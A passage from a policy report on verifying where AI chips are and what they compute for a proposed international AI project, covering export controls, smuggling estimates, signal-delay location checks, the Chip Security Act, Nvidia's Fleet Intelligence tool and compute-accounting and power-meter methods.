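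Experts disagree about how well return requests would work. Avellar and Grunewald rate them highly. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged location methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They found that mail-in inspections, apparently much the same idea as return requests, were not secure enough, and neither was video. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, says in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that only physical inspections and signal-delay checks, which time a chip's replies to distant servers, met all four criteria. Nobody yet uses return requests to enforce export controls, so there is no track record to settle the question.

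### Insiders

Employees often know things that cameras can't show, such as why a training run stopped early or which project an unlabelled cluster serves. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well because they have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim, from how a company develops its models to how many chips a factory makes. Export enforcement already depends partly on insiders, as BIS uses tips from industry and companies' reports of their own violations, along with trade data and intelligence.

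A whistleblower programme needs a channel that the employer cannot monitor and some protection for the people who use it. Inspectors need to be able to choose whom they interview and to speak to them alone. An employee may be mistaken or have a grudge, so inspectors should treat what they hear as a lead to follow up.

A simple calculation shows why Baker and colleagues are less sure than Scher and Thiergart that these methods would work. If n people know about a violation, and each independently has a chance p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is:

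1 − (1 − p)^n

If 200 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of speaking, the chance that at least one speaks is 87%. It falls to 18% if only 20 people know, or if 200 know but each has only a 0.1% chance of speaking. A government can lower both numbers by telling fewer people and choosing the most loyal. It can also frighten everyone at the same time, which means the chances are no longer independent and the true figure is lower than this calculation gives.

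Large training runs are hard to staff with only 20 people, which helps inspectors. But AI now does a growing share of the work at leading laboratories, so fewer people may need to know about a run.

### How much gets past

American export controls have used most of the older methods for several years, but a great many chips have still reached China. Tavenner cites "one estimate" that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips there in 2024 and 2025, but does not name the source. It is probably Epoch AI, a research group and one of two organisations mentioned in the same interview as having modelled the total.

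Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power diverted to China through 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. One newer chip can count as several H100-equivalents, which could explain why the number of physical chips is lower.

The other organisation is the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its working paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. Grunewald and Fist drew partly on 132 listings in Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but they call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

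The estimates vary widely because researchers can only count the smuggling that someone has found. According to Epoch AI, indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. That is about 45% of the median estimate of the total, but only 19% of the estimate at the top of the range. A joint project could not count on catching even 45% of cheats in time, because much of the evidence came out after the chips had gone.

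However, these results come from an agency with little money and old technology. Congress approved a 23% increase for BIS for 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year, a seventh of the unexplained gap in the Malaysian trade figures. Avellar and Grunewald do not think this request would fully close the agency's resource shortfall, and they suggest relying on private auditors for much of the work. Nobody has tried a regime with several times as many inspectors, which might perform much better.

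If China wanted to join the project, an honest declaration would also have to include the smuggled chips. Their owners obtained them in breach of American law and would have good reason to leave them out. Omitting them would matter, because even Epoch AI's lowest estimate is many times what a large covert training run would need. The project might have to offer an amnesty to get a complete list.

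### Export rules that grade access by trust

The United States came close to running a worldwide system of tiered access in January 2025, when BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced caps on the total computing power they could import, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China, remained largely shut out. The rule also controlled exports of some closed model weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that BIS meant to offer access to large clusters and the most advanced American models as a reward to companies and countries that accepted security measures.

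Under the rule, a country's group depended on its relations with Washington, and no cap was due to rise when a verification tool was ready. The rule was also never properly tested, because BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of it was due to take effect, that it would not be enforced, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Any company that had spent four months preparing to meet the conditions gained little from doing so. Applicants to a joint project might want the terms of each tier in a treaty, where one government could not drop them so easily.

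Under the Data Center Validated End User programme, BIS vets individual data centres instead of countries. Exporters can then supply an approved data centre without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the operator keeps inventory logs and reports to BIS twice a year, as Avellar and Grunewald describe. The Diffusion Rule would have added baseline security obligations from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. A joint project could likewise offer easier access in exchange for disclosure, without waiting for new technology. However, chips could be missing for months before the operator had to file a false report to hide this, so the project would also need surprise visits to check the logs.

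BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also relaxed one rule for China, moving Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to Tang and Tran, total shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American users, and the licence holder must restrict resale and identify the people who will use the chips, including remotely. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit compliance well inside China, where owners can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. They also warn that more monitoring gives China more reason to rely on its own chips, which would weaken the leverage that made the conditions possible. A joint project that offered access to chips as a membership privilege would face the same problem.

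Companies could also avoid the controls by renting chips abroad. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, so a Chinese company could use, in a third country, chips it could not import. In November, BIS (2026) presented a new rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding the restrictions like this.

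The US rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined speed, or about 760 H100s. Sites that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing its chips among several buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

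Satellites can reliably find data centres only if they hold about 10,000 H100s or more, so they will not be much help in enforcing a limit of 760. Enforcement will depend on exporters investigating their customers and data centres keeping honest records. The same rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule.

The United States also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries. An honest Malaysian buyer now needs permission because of what other people in Malaysia may have done. Much like an applicant waiting for an unfinished verification tool, the buyer can do nothing to remove the obstacle.

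The experts convened by the Institute for Security and Technology also discussed a "tiered cloud" in 2026. Customers would have to pass strict identity checks and meet geographic limits to rent frontier chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, while access would be broader for older hardware and routine work. The group thought this "quite doable" for data centres abroad, because the United States could attach the conditions to the exported chips. Applying the scheme to foreigners who use machines inside the United States would be legally harder. The tiered cloud, too, would grade access by the hardware and the customer, and would not depend on better verification tools.

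### Access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart accept that most of the ideal verification technology is years away, but argue that physical access can often replace it. Inspectors can count chips that have no secure way to report their own location, and leave cameras behind to see whether anyone moves them. This work could start at once if governments agreed. Inspectors could also limit how chips are used. Without a device that reliably recognises training, they could restrict the connections between small groups of chips, so that each group could answer users' questions but the groups could not efficiently train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

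The argument relies on a great deal of political will. A government has to let foreign inspectors into some of its most sensitive buildings, where they may learn how large its AI programme is and how it is protected. The operator can cover screens and escort the inspectors, but every such precaution also makes violations easier to hide.

Permanent access also requires many inspectors. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five, allowing for holidays and illness. If a member has 100,000 chips at 20 sites and the project wants two inspectors on duty at each, it would need 200 inspectors for that member alone. Spreading the same chips over 100 sites would raise that to 1,000. Scher and Thiergart expect that states secretly breaking a ban on large training runs would spread the work over many sites, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres. A project could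 reduce the number of inspectors needed by supplying chips on the condition that members keep them at a few sites.

Declarations, inspections and export controls cannot replace all verification technology. An inspector standing beside a rack cannot see what it is computing. Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code and data. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Inspectors also need to know that a building exists before they can use a right to enter it.

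Some applicants for membership could choose how long to wait. A state that admitted resident inspectors could receive certain chips now, while one that insisted on remote checks would have to wait until the technology for them was ready. The choice would be easier for a state such as Canada, which already shares intelligence with the United States, than for China.

### Claims that inspectors can and cannot check today

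The following table applies these methods to claims that a joint project might ask a member to prove. It assumes that the member's government lets inspectors in but may be trying to deceive them.

| Claim | Can inspectors check it now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| These 10,000 chips are in this building today | Yes, by visiting and testing a sample | Convincing fakes |
| The chips have not moved since the last visit | Only with cameras or resident inspectors | Staged video, shortage of staff |
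| No restricted company owns this user | Partly | Hidden owners |
| This user did less than 10^24 FLOP on the project's own machines | Yes, from the project's records | Several accounts working together |
| This user did less than 10^24 FLOP on the member's machines | Only if the member's logs are honest | The member keeps the logs |
| These chips ran finished models and trained no new ones | Not reliably, unless inspectors restrict the connections | Disguised training |
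| The member has no undeclared data centres | No, though satellites or insiders may reveal some | Small or scattered sites |
| Nobody has made an unauthorised copy of the weights | No | Copies are small and easy to hide |

Even a confident yes in the first row is soon out of date. Inspectors who count 10,000 chips on Monday do not know where those chips are on Friday, and staffing weekly visits to every data centre would cost far more than most governments have so far been willing to spend on the problem.

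## Verifying where chips are

A location check that worked over a network would let inspectors repeat a count of chips a few days later without travelling. The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick answer must come from somewhere near the sender. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls such schemes the most promising approach.

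### Timing a reply

The check needs trusted computers at known places, called landmark servers, and a secret key inside each chip. It has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, producing a reply that nobody without the key could produce.
3. The reply reaches the server, which stops the timer and confirms that the signature belongs to the chip in question.
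4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The challenge has to be new each time. Otherwise, an operator could record a reply and play it back from a computer right next to the server.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the signal has to go out and back, so:

Maximum distance (km) = round-trip time (ms) × 200 ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 ms puts the chip within 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 2 ms, the limit is 200 km too large.

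Signals travel faster by radio through open air, at about 300 km per ms, than through fibre, so a government that built a chain of microwave relays could make a chip look closer than it was. A verifier worried about this could assume the higher speed and accept a looser limit on the chip's distance.

| Round trip | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at the speed of light in air |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
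| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 100 ms | 10,000 km | 15,000 km |

Suppose a member declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore gets the chip's reply in 5 ms. The chip is within 500 km of the server, or 750 km on the cautious assumption. Hainan, in the far south of China, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the reply rules out China, the place that matters most to American regulators. It does not confirm that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, or even in Malaysia. Several servers in different directions would narrow the area further.

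Verifying a chip's country is harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so if a server there got a reply from a chip in 2 ms, the chip could be on either side of the border. The project would have to inspect data centres in person or place servers very close to them.

An operator can always delay a reply, but that only enlarges the area where the chip might be. Routing the message through another country has the same effect, because the signal still has to reach the chip and return. At fibre speed, a reply that takes 200 ms could have come from anywhere on Earth. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that regulators could treat an implausibly wide area as a sign of tampering. Network congestion might also be the cause, so the server should repeat the test and keep the fastest reply.

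### The key

All this assumes that the chip itself signed the reply. A smuggler who copied the key out of a chip could load it onto an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would reply promptly and correctly while the chip ran in China.

James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the chip's own silicon, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools. A reseller is unlikely to own them, but a government with a semiconductor laboratory might.

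If every chip has a different key, copying one key hides only one chip, and a state that wanted to hide 10,000 chips would have to repeat the work 10,000 times. But if someone found a software flaw that exposed the keys of a whole product line, the project could no longer trust a reply from any chip of that type, including chips that belong to honest members.

Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes replacing the key with a hardware fingerprint, meaning physical quirks that distinguish one graphics processing unit (GPU, the usual kind of AI chip) from others of the same model. Their proof of concept recognised previously seen chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Telling 100,000 chips apart is much harder, because they form about 5 billion pairs and a method that confused one pair in a million would confuse 5,000 pairs. The verifier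 would also need to know that no other machine could imitate the fingerprint.

The landmark servers have to be trustworthy too. If a member's government ran the nearest one, it could alter the clock or misreport the server's position. The project could have different members run the servers and then compare the results. This might also reassure a rival that would not trust American measurements.

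### Chips that do not answer

A chip in a crate has no power or network connection, so it cannot reply to a location check. This is a considerable gap, because investigators have found that smuggling typically happens in transit, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in a country such as Malaysia legally receives the chips, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears.

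A missing reply is informative only if someone knows the chip should have replied, so IAPS recommends combining the timing checks with a central chip registry. Even then, investigators would know which chips had not replied but not where those chips were.

Chips can also stop responding after installation. An owner of 100,000 chips would lose about 450 a year to ordinary faults at the 0.45% annual replacement rate in the fleet that Avellar and Grunewald cite. A dishonest owner could sell that many working chips and report them as broken. To catch this, inspectors would have to ask owners to return their broken chips.

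Timing checks cannot locate chips that never had the function they rely on. These include most of the chips already smuggled into China and, unless Beijing agreed to add a similar function, all chips made by Chinese companies. If China joined the project, timing checks on Nvidia's products would cover only part of China's computing power.

A location check also does not reveal who is using a chip or what for. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass the check in either case. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers working remotely on American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript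 of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that a location check would reveal nothing about the customer's work and would not even give the chip's exact position. That makes the check easier for governments to accept, because they could agree to it without exposing their research.

### Comparing the methods

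CSET's October 2026 study, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most systematic comparison of ways to verify where chips are. It considers five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and signal-delay checks.

Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four of CSET's criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that every other method fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. GPS signals, for example, often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, and an operator can fake them.

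The researchers compared the costs of the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario.

That is a strong result about value for money, but a project would also want to know how many cheats each method catches in total. Suppose timing checks cost $1 million and find 50 missing chips, while inspections cost $20 million and find 500. The timing checks find twice as many chips per dollar, but a project about to hand over something it can't take back might still pay for the inspections. The 10 million scenarios also come from a model, which cannot replace experience with smugglers who are trying to evade detection.

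Feldgoise himself says that signal-delay checks have serious limitations, and he recommends supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results. CSET expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. Some smugglers might give up, but Feldgoise says the exact number is unknowable. That is a problem for a project trying to estimate d, the chance of detecting cheating in time.

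CSET also recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, and an accession clause could give applicants the same choice.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to location verification. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer attributes a higher estimate to IAPS of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year. Renting existing servers could explain some of the difference, and a demonstration on H100 chips used rented Google machines. Even the highest figure is small compared with the value of smuggled chips. AI Frontiers describes a deal in which more than 8,000 chips were worth $300 million, or about $37,000 each. At that price, $12.5 million would buy fewer than 350 chips.

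### A law written around readiness

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to use this kind of technology. It also addresses the problem of imposing a duty before anyone knows how good the tools will be, which a joint project would face too.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted it. The mechanism would have to do this as far as practicable, using "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment".

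The deadlines have slipped since the bill first appeared:

| Duty | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Require reports when a mechanism cannot rule out diversion | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Assess better mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Require the better mechanisms, if appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

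If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic mechanism would be due by December 2027, but improved ones might not be required until December 2030, if ever. The Commerce Department could act before these deadlines. Rehman suspects that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the timetable.

The duty has also changed. An amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2025) called for a mechanism that "permits location verification". The March version calls for verification of diversion and lets the department choose the mechanism, which can be software, firmware (the low-level code that runs a chip), hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Inspectors already carry out audits, so industry could not plausibly argue that every option was infeasible. But the department could satisfy the law without new technology, and Rehman points out that "periodic"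 visits need not be surprise visits.

The readiness conditions described earlier make an applicant wait until the verification tool is good enough, however long that takes. The Act takes almost the opposite approach. It sets a deadline but no fixed standard, and exports continue in the meantime. An applicant to a joint project would much prefer the Act's approach, but the founders might not, because they would have to accept whatever check existed on the due date.

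Because the bill ties feasibility to the date of enactment, a much better technique that became practical six months afterward would fall outside the basic duty, and the department would have to add it later as an improved mechanism. The wording protects companies from a standard that nobody can yet meet, but it also gives them little reason to finish the better technique quickly.

The passages that Rehman quotes do not define "feasible and appropriate" by specifying an adversary, a test or a passing standard. The Commerce Secretary would decide what the phrase meant, after hearing mainly from people with a stake in the decision.

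The Act also would not give anyone a way to switch off a chip found in the wrong place. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that impairs a chip, such as a kill switch. The Fund, which supports the bill, describes this as a prohibition, but the wording it quotes only prevents the Act from being used to require such mechanisms. A project that wanted to withdraw computing power remotely would need separate terms.

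Congress had not passed the Act by 4 December 2026, but it was close. In July, lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill, which drew a protest from Beijing, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. His was the last approval needed to attach them, and negotiators expected to release the text within days, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but the deadlines could still change in the final text.

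### Who says it is feasible

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The association and other trade groups had already asked Congress in July 2025 to fully review technical feasibility before legislating.

Nvidia had apparently been saying something different in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that when the safeguards came up in his technical discussions with the company, its representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" (MIT Technology Review, November, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026).

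Foster's account has weaknesses as evidence. He wants the bill to pass, he said Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the story. But other signs suggest he is right. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia had acknowledged by May 2025 that a system for sending limited data on a chip's location was technically feasible. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, did not think the necessary update would be much work. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters in 2025 that Google already tracked its own AI chips.

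The association and Foster could both be correct, because "feasible" can mean that engineers can build a tool or that the tool will survive an attack, and the two sides have mostly argued without saying which they mean. Nvidia might be able to ship a location function within months, but the function might still be untested against a government that wanted to defeat it. Google's system is weak evidence that such a function would withstand an attack, since Google has no reason to deceive itself about where its chips are.

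Companies have commercial reasons to oppose or support mandatory location checks. Nvidia worries that foreign customers will distrust chips that report their location, and some might switch to a Chinese supplier such as Huawei. GeoComply, which sells location-checking technology, would benefit from a mandate. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urges Congress to pass the bill and says the technology already exists.

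A joint project's rule would also affect whether chip companies have reason to call location verification ready. Under the Chip Security Act, companies can keep exporting while the tools are immature, so a location function is mostly a cost to them and they have reason to call it unready. If a project withheld chips from applicants until the function worked, every month of delay would cost Nvidia sales, which would give the company reason to be optimistic about the technology.

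A project should therefore not let the supplier's opinion settle the matter in either case. The project needs help from Nvidia's engineers, who know more about the chips than anyone else, but it can ask for things that outsiders can test, such as the firmware, sample chips and a full description of how the key is stored. It could also require the company to put its view on feasibility in writing, which would at least make it harder for the company to tell legislators one thing and let a trade association say another.

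Nvidia's public statements on smuggling have proved unreliable. In 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026, he told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

### What Nvidia offers now

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers use to monitor the condition and performance of their chips across data centres. It also checks the chips' location, using data from the servers and the time that messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is a respectable trial but well below the number of chips that researchers think smugglers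 have taken to China.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The announcement came three days before Huang appeared in the Senate and about eight months after Nvidia's trade association had called tracking mandates potentially infeasible.

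Nvidia's requirement that overseas customers deploy a GPU location tool has gaps. *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain whether customers must add the tool to older equipment. It also cautions that the software is not a built-in GPS tracker or a remote off switch. Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites to check that chips are still in place. The company earlier confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

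A joint project could reasonably use Fleet Intelligence to find careless record-keeping among friendly members. It would be much less convincing against a hostile government, which would control the servers running the software and could try to feed it false data. An independent red team would have to determine how hard that is.

A Chinese applicant would object that an American company collects the results. China's cybersecurity regulator has already summoned Nvidia to ask whether its chips contain backdoors, according to Nellis and Martina's *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*. Nvidia denies that they do, and software experts told the reporters that the company could add location checks without weakening security. Beijing may be harder to persuade if the stricter bill Foster plans for 2027 becomes law. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the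 licence would be checked before the chip could connect.

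## Verifying what chips are used for

A chip can be where its owner declared it and still be training a forbidden model. To rule this out, a project needs workload verification, which checks that chips ran the declared computations and no others. Inspectors can do part of this with arithmetic and part with devices attached to existing chips. Functions built into future chips might verify workloads more directly.

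### Counting unexplained chip-hours

Compute accounting compares the work a group of chips could have done with the work inspectors have confirmed. If the difference is too small for a forbidden training run, inspectors do not need to know how the remaining capacity was used. They can measure work in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), which is how cloud companies usually bill.

Suppose a member has 10,000 chips for a 30-day month, or 720 hours. That makes 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors verify 95% of them, 360,000 remain unexplained. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so:

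Unexplained computing = 360,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a twentieth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. An American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but a later order revoked it in January 2025. Under MIRI's much stricter draft treaty, the unexplained computing would be half the 10^24 FLOP at which training is banned, and 50 times the level at which a training run needs approval.

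The same 5% matters more in a larger fleet. 100,000 such chips could do about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, and 5% of that is six times the EU threshold. The table shows how much of the fleet's work inspectors would have to verify to rule out one hidden run of a given size.

| Size of hidden run | Where the threshold comes from | Share of work to verify |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's draft ban | 99.92% |
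| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | 99.2% |
| 10^26 FLOP | Revoked US order | 92% |
| 10^27 FLOP | Forethought's limit | 21% |

A project with Forethought's generous limit could therefore tolerate rough instruments, while MIRI's ban would need almost perfect ones.

Even a small gap leaves room to modify an existing model. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original, according to a study cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). At that rate, the 5 × 10^23 FLOP in the example would be enough to fine-tune a 10^25 FLOP model at least five times.

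Inspectors also have to decide what counts as verified. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for three signs of undeclared work: declared jobs that run more slowly than they should, chips that use more electricity than the jobs need, and physical signals that do not match the jobs. All three require an estimate of how an honest operator's chips would behave. If inspectors assume that chips reach 50% of their peak speed and an honest but inefficient operator manages only 40%, a fifth of the operator's capacity will look unexplained. Inspectors could help the operator run its chips more efficiently, but between rivals this would amount to transferring technology.

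Regulators do not yet verify what chips are used for. Ansari found that the EU, American and British schemes all relied on developers' own figures for computing use, with no independent technical way to confirm them.

### Recording the traffic

Off-chip monitoring uses devices attached to the cables or power supply of existing chips, so inspectors do not have to trust the company that made the chips or wait for a new generation. But they have to infer from outside what a chip did, which is less precise than monitoring on the chip itself.

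One such device is a network tap, which copies data passing along a cable. Baker and colleagues suggest logging a random sample of the traffic between racks, servers or individual chips and comparing it with the declared work. Capturing all traffic between chips would require engineers to redesign proprietary hardware, some of which is packaged with the chips. Taps placed further from the chips avoid this redesign but miss much of the traffic. Inspectors can't read encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key. A precise system might also need one device for every chip, and analysts expected Nvidia to ship at least 1.5 million H100s in 2024.

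Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose monitoring the links between a data centre and the outside world. Their gateway device, which they described in June, would work in four steps:

1. All data entering or leaving the data centre passes through the gateway. Physical monitoring makes sure there is no other route.
2. The gateway standardises the format and timing of messages, so that these cannot carry hidden signals.
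3. It computes a hash of the contents, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
4. Inspectors later pick hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work would really have produced it.

Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light between two fibres, give each side a copy of what the other's components send, so neither side has to trust the other's electronics.

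The random checks take little work. If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance that k checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreported one record in 1,000, however much traffic there was.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed the gateway but not built it. Their simulation, written in Python, handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because other engineers have built equipment that filters traffic at that rate. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

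The evidence on concealment consists of calculations, because nobody has attacked a real gateway. The largest remaining leak is in the answers that AI models send to users, because small differences in how chips do arithmetic make those answers hard to reproduce exactly. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to get a one-terabyte model out in under three days. Making answers exactly reproducible would close most of this leak. The designers think software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026 shows this is practical at scale.

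The gateway would also not prevent hidden work. It is meant to stop the results from leaving, which is less useful when the valuable result is a short answer rather than a large model. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want other instruments inside the data centre.

Inspectors today could use the cruder method of restricting the connections between groups of chips, but it is becoming less reliable. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier training.

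### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power cable might be a simple way to count operations. Mauricio Baker, lead author of the 2025 verification framework that suggested such sensors, has since helped test how well this works.

Electricity use is only a rough guide to how much computing a chip has done, because some operations use more energy than others. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. Most of the difference came from the number format, meaning how many digits the chip uses in each calculation. The same amount of electricity could therefore run about 25 times as many operations in one case as in another.

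The researchers calculated the most hidden work that a meter could fail to rule out, as a share of what the chip could do in the declared format. Let h be the share that the declared work takes up. The hidden share cannot exceed either of these limits:

Energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b

Capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation uses, and r_hidden is the least that a hidden one uses. The term b allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and γ is the speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones.

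If inspectors have confirmed the declared number format, the measured energies are 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules, b is about 0.26 and γ is 2. The worst case occurs at h = 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16. The meter could therefore miss more work than the chip could have done by working only in the declared format.

The worst-case figure of 1.16 assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at the same time, which may be impossible on a real chip. But in an experiment, hidden work run alongside declared work used 0.41 of the chip's capacity while total energy use matched that of an honest run. The true worst case is between 0.41 and 1.16.

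Other information makes the meter much more useful. Each row below adds to the one above it.

| What inspectors also know | Most hidden work possible |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| That hidden work costs at least as much energy as two measured AI workloads | 0.071 |
| That the chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

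The figure in the second row depends on inspectors knowing the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can currently observe reliably. If they don't know it, re-running the work would leave the figure at about 1. Even the best result, 0.059, is slightly more than the 5% gap in the example of 10,000 chips. Kimpson and colleagues also used the chip's internal energy counter instead of an external meter. They have no formula for a whole data centre.

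### Recognising training from outside

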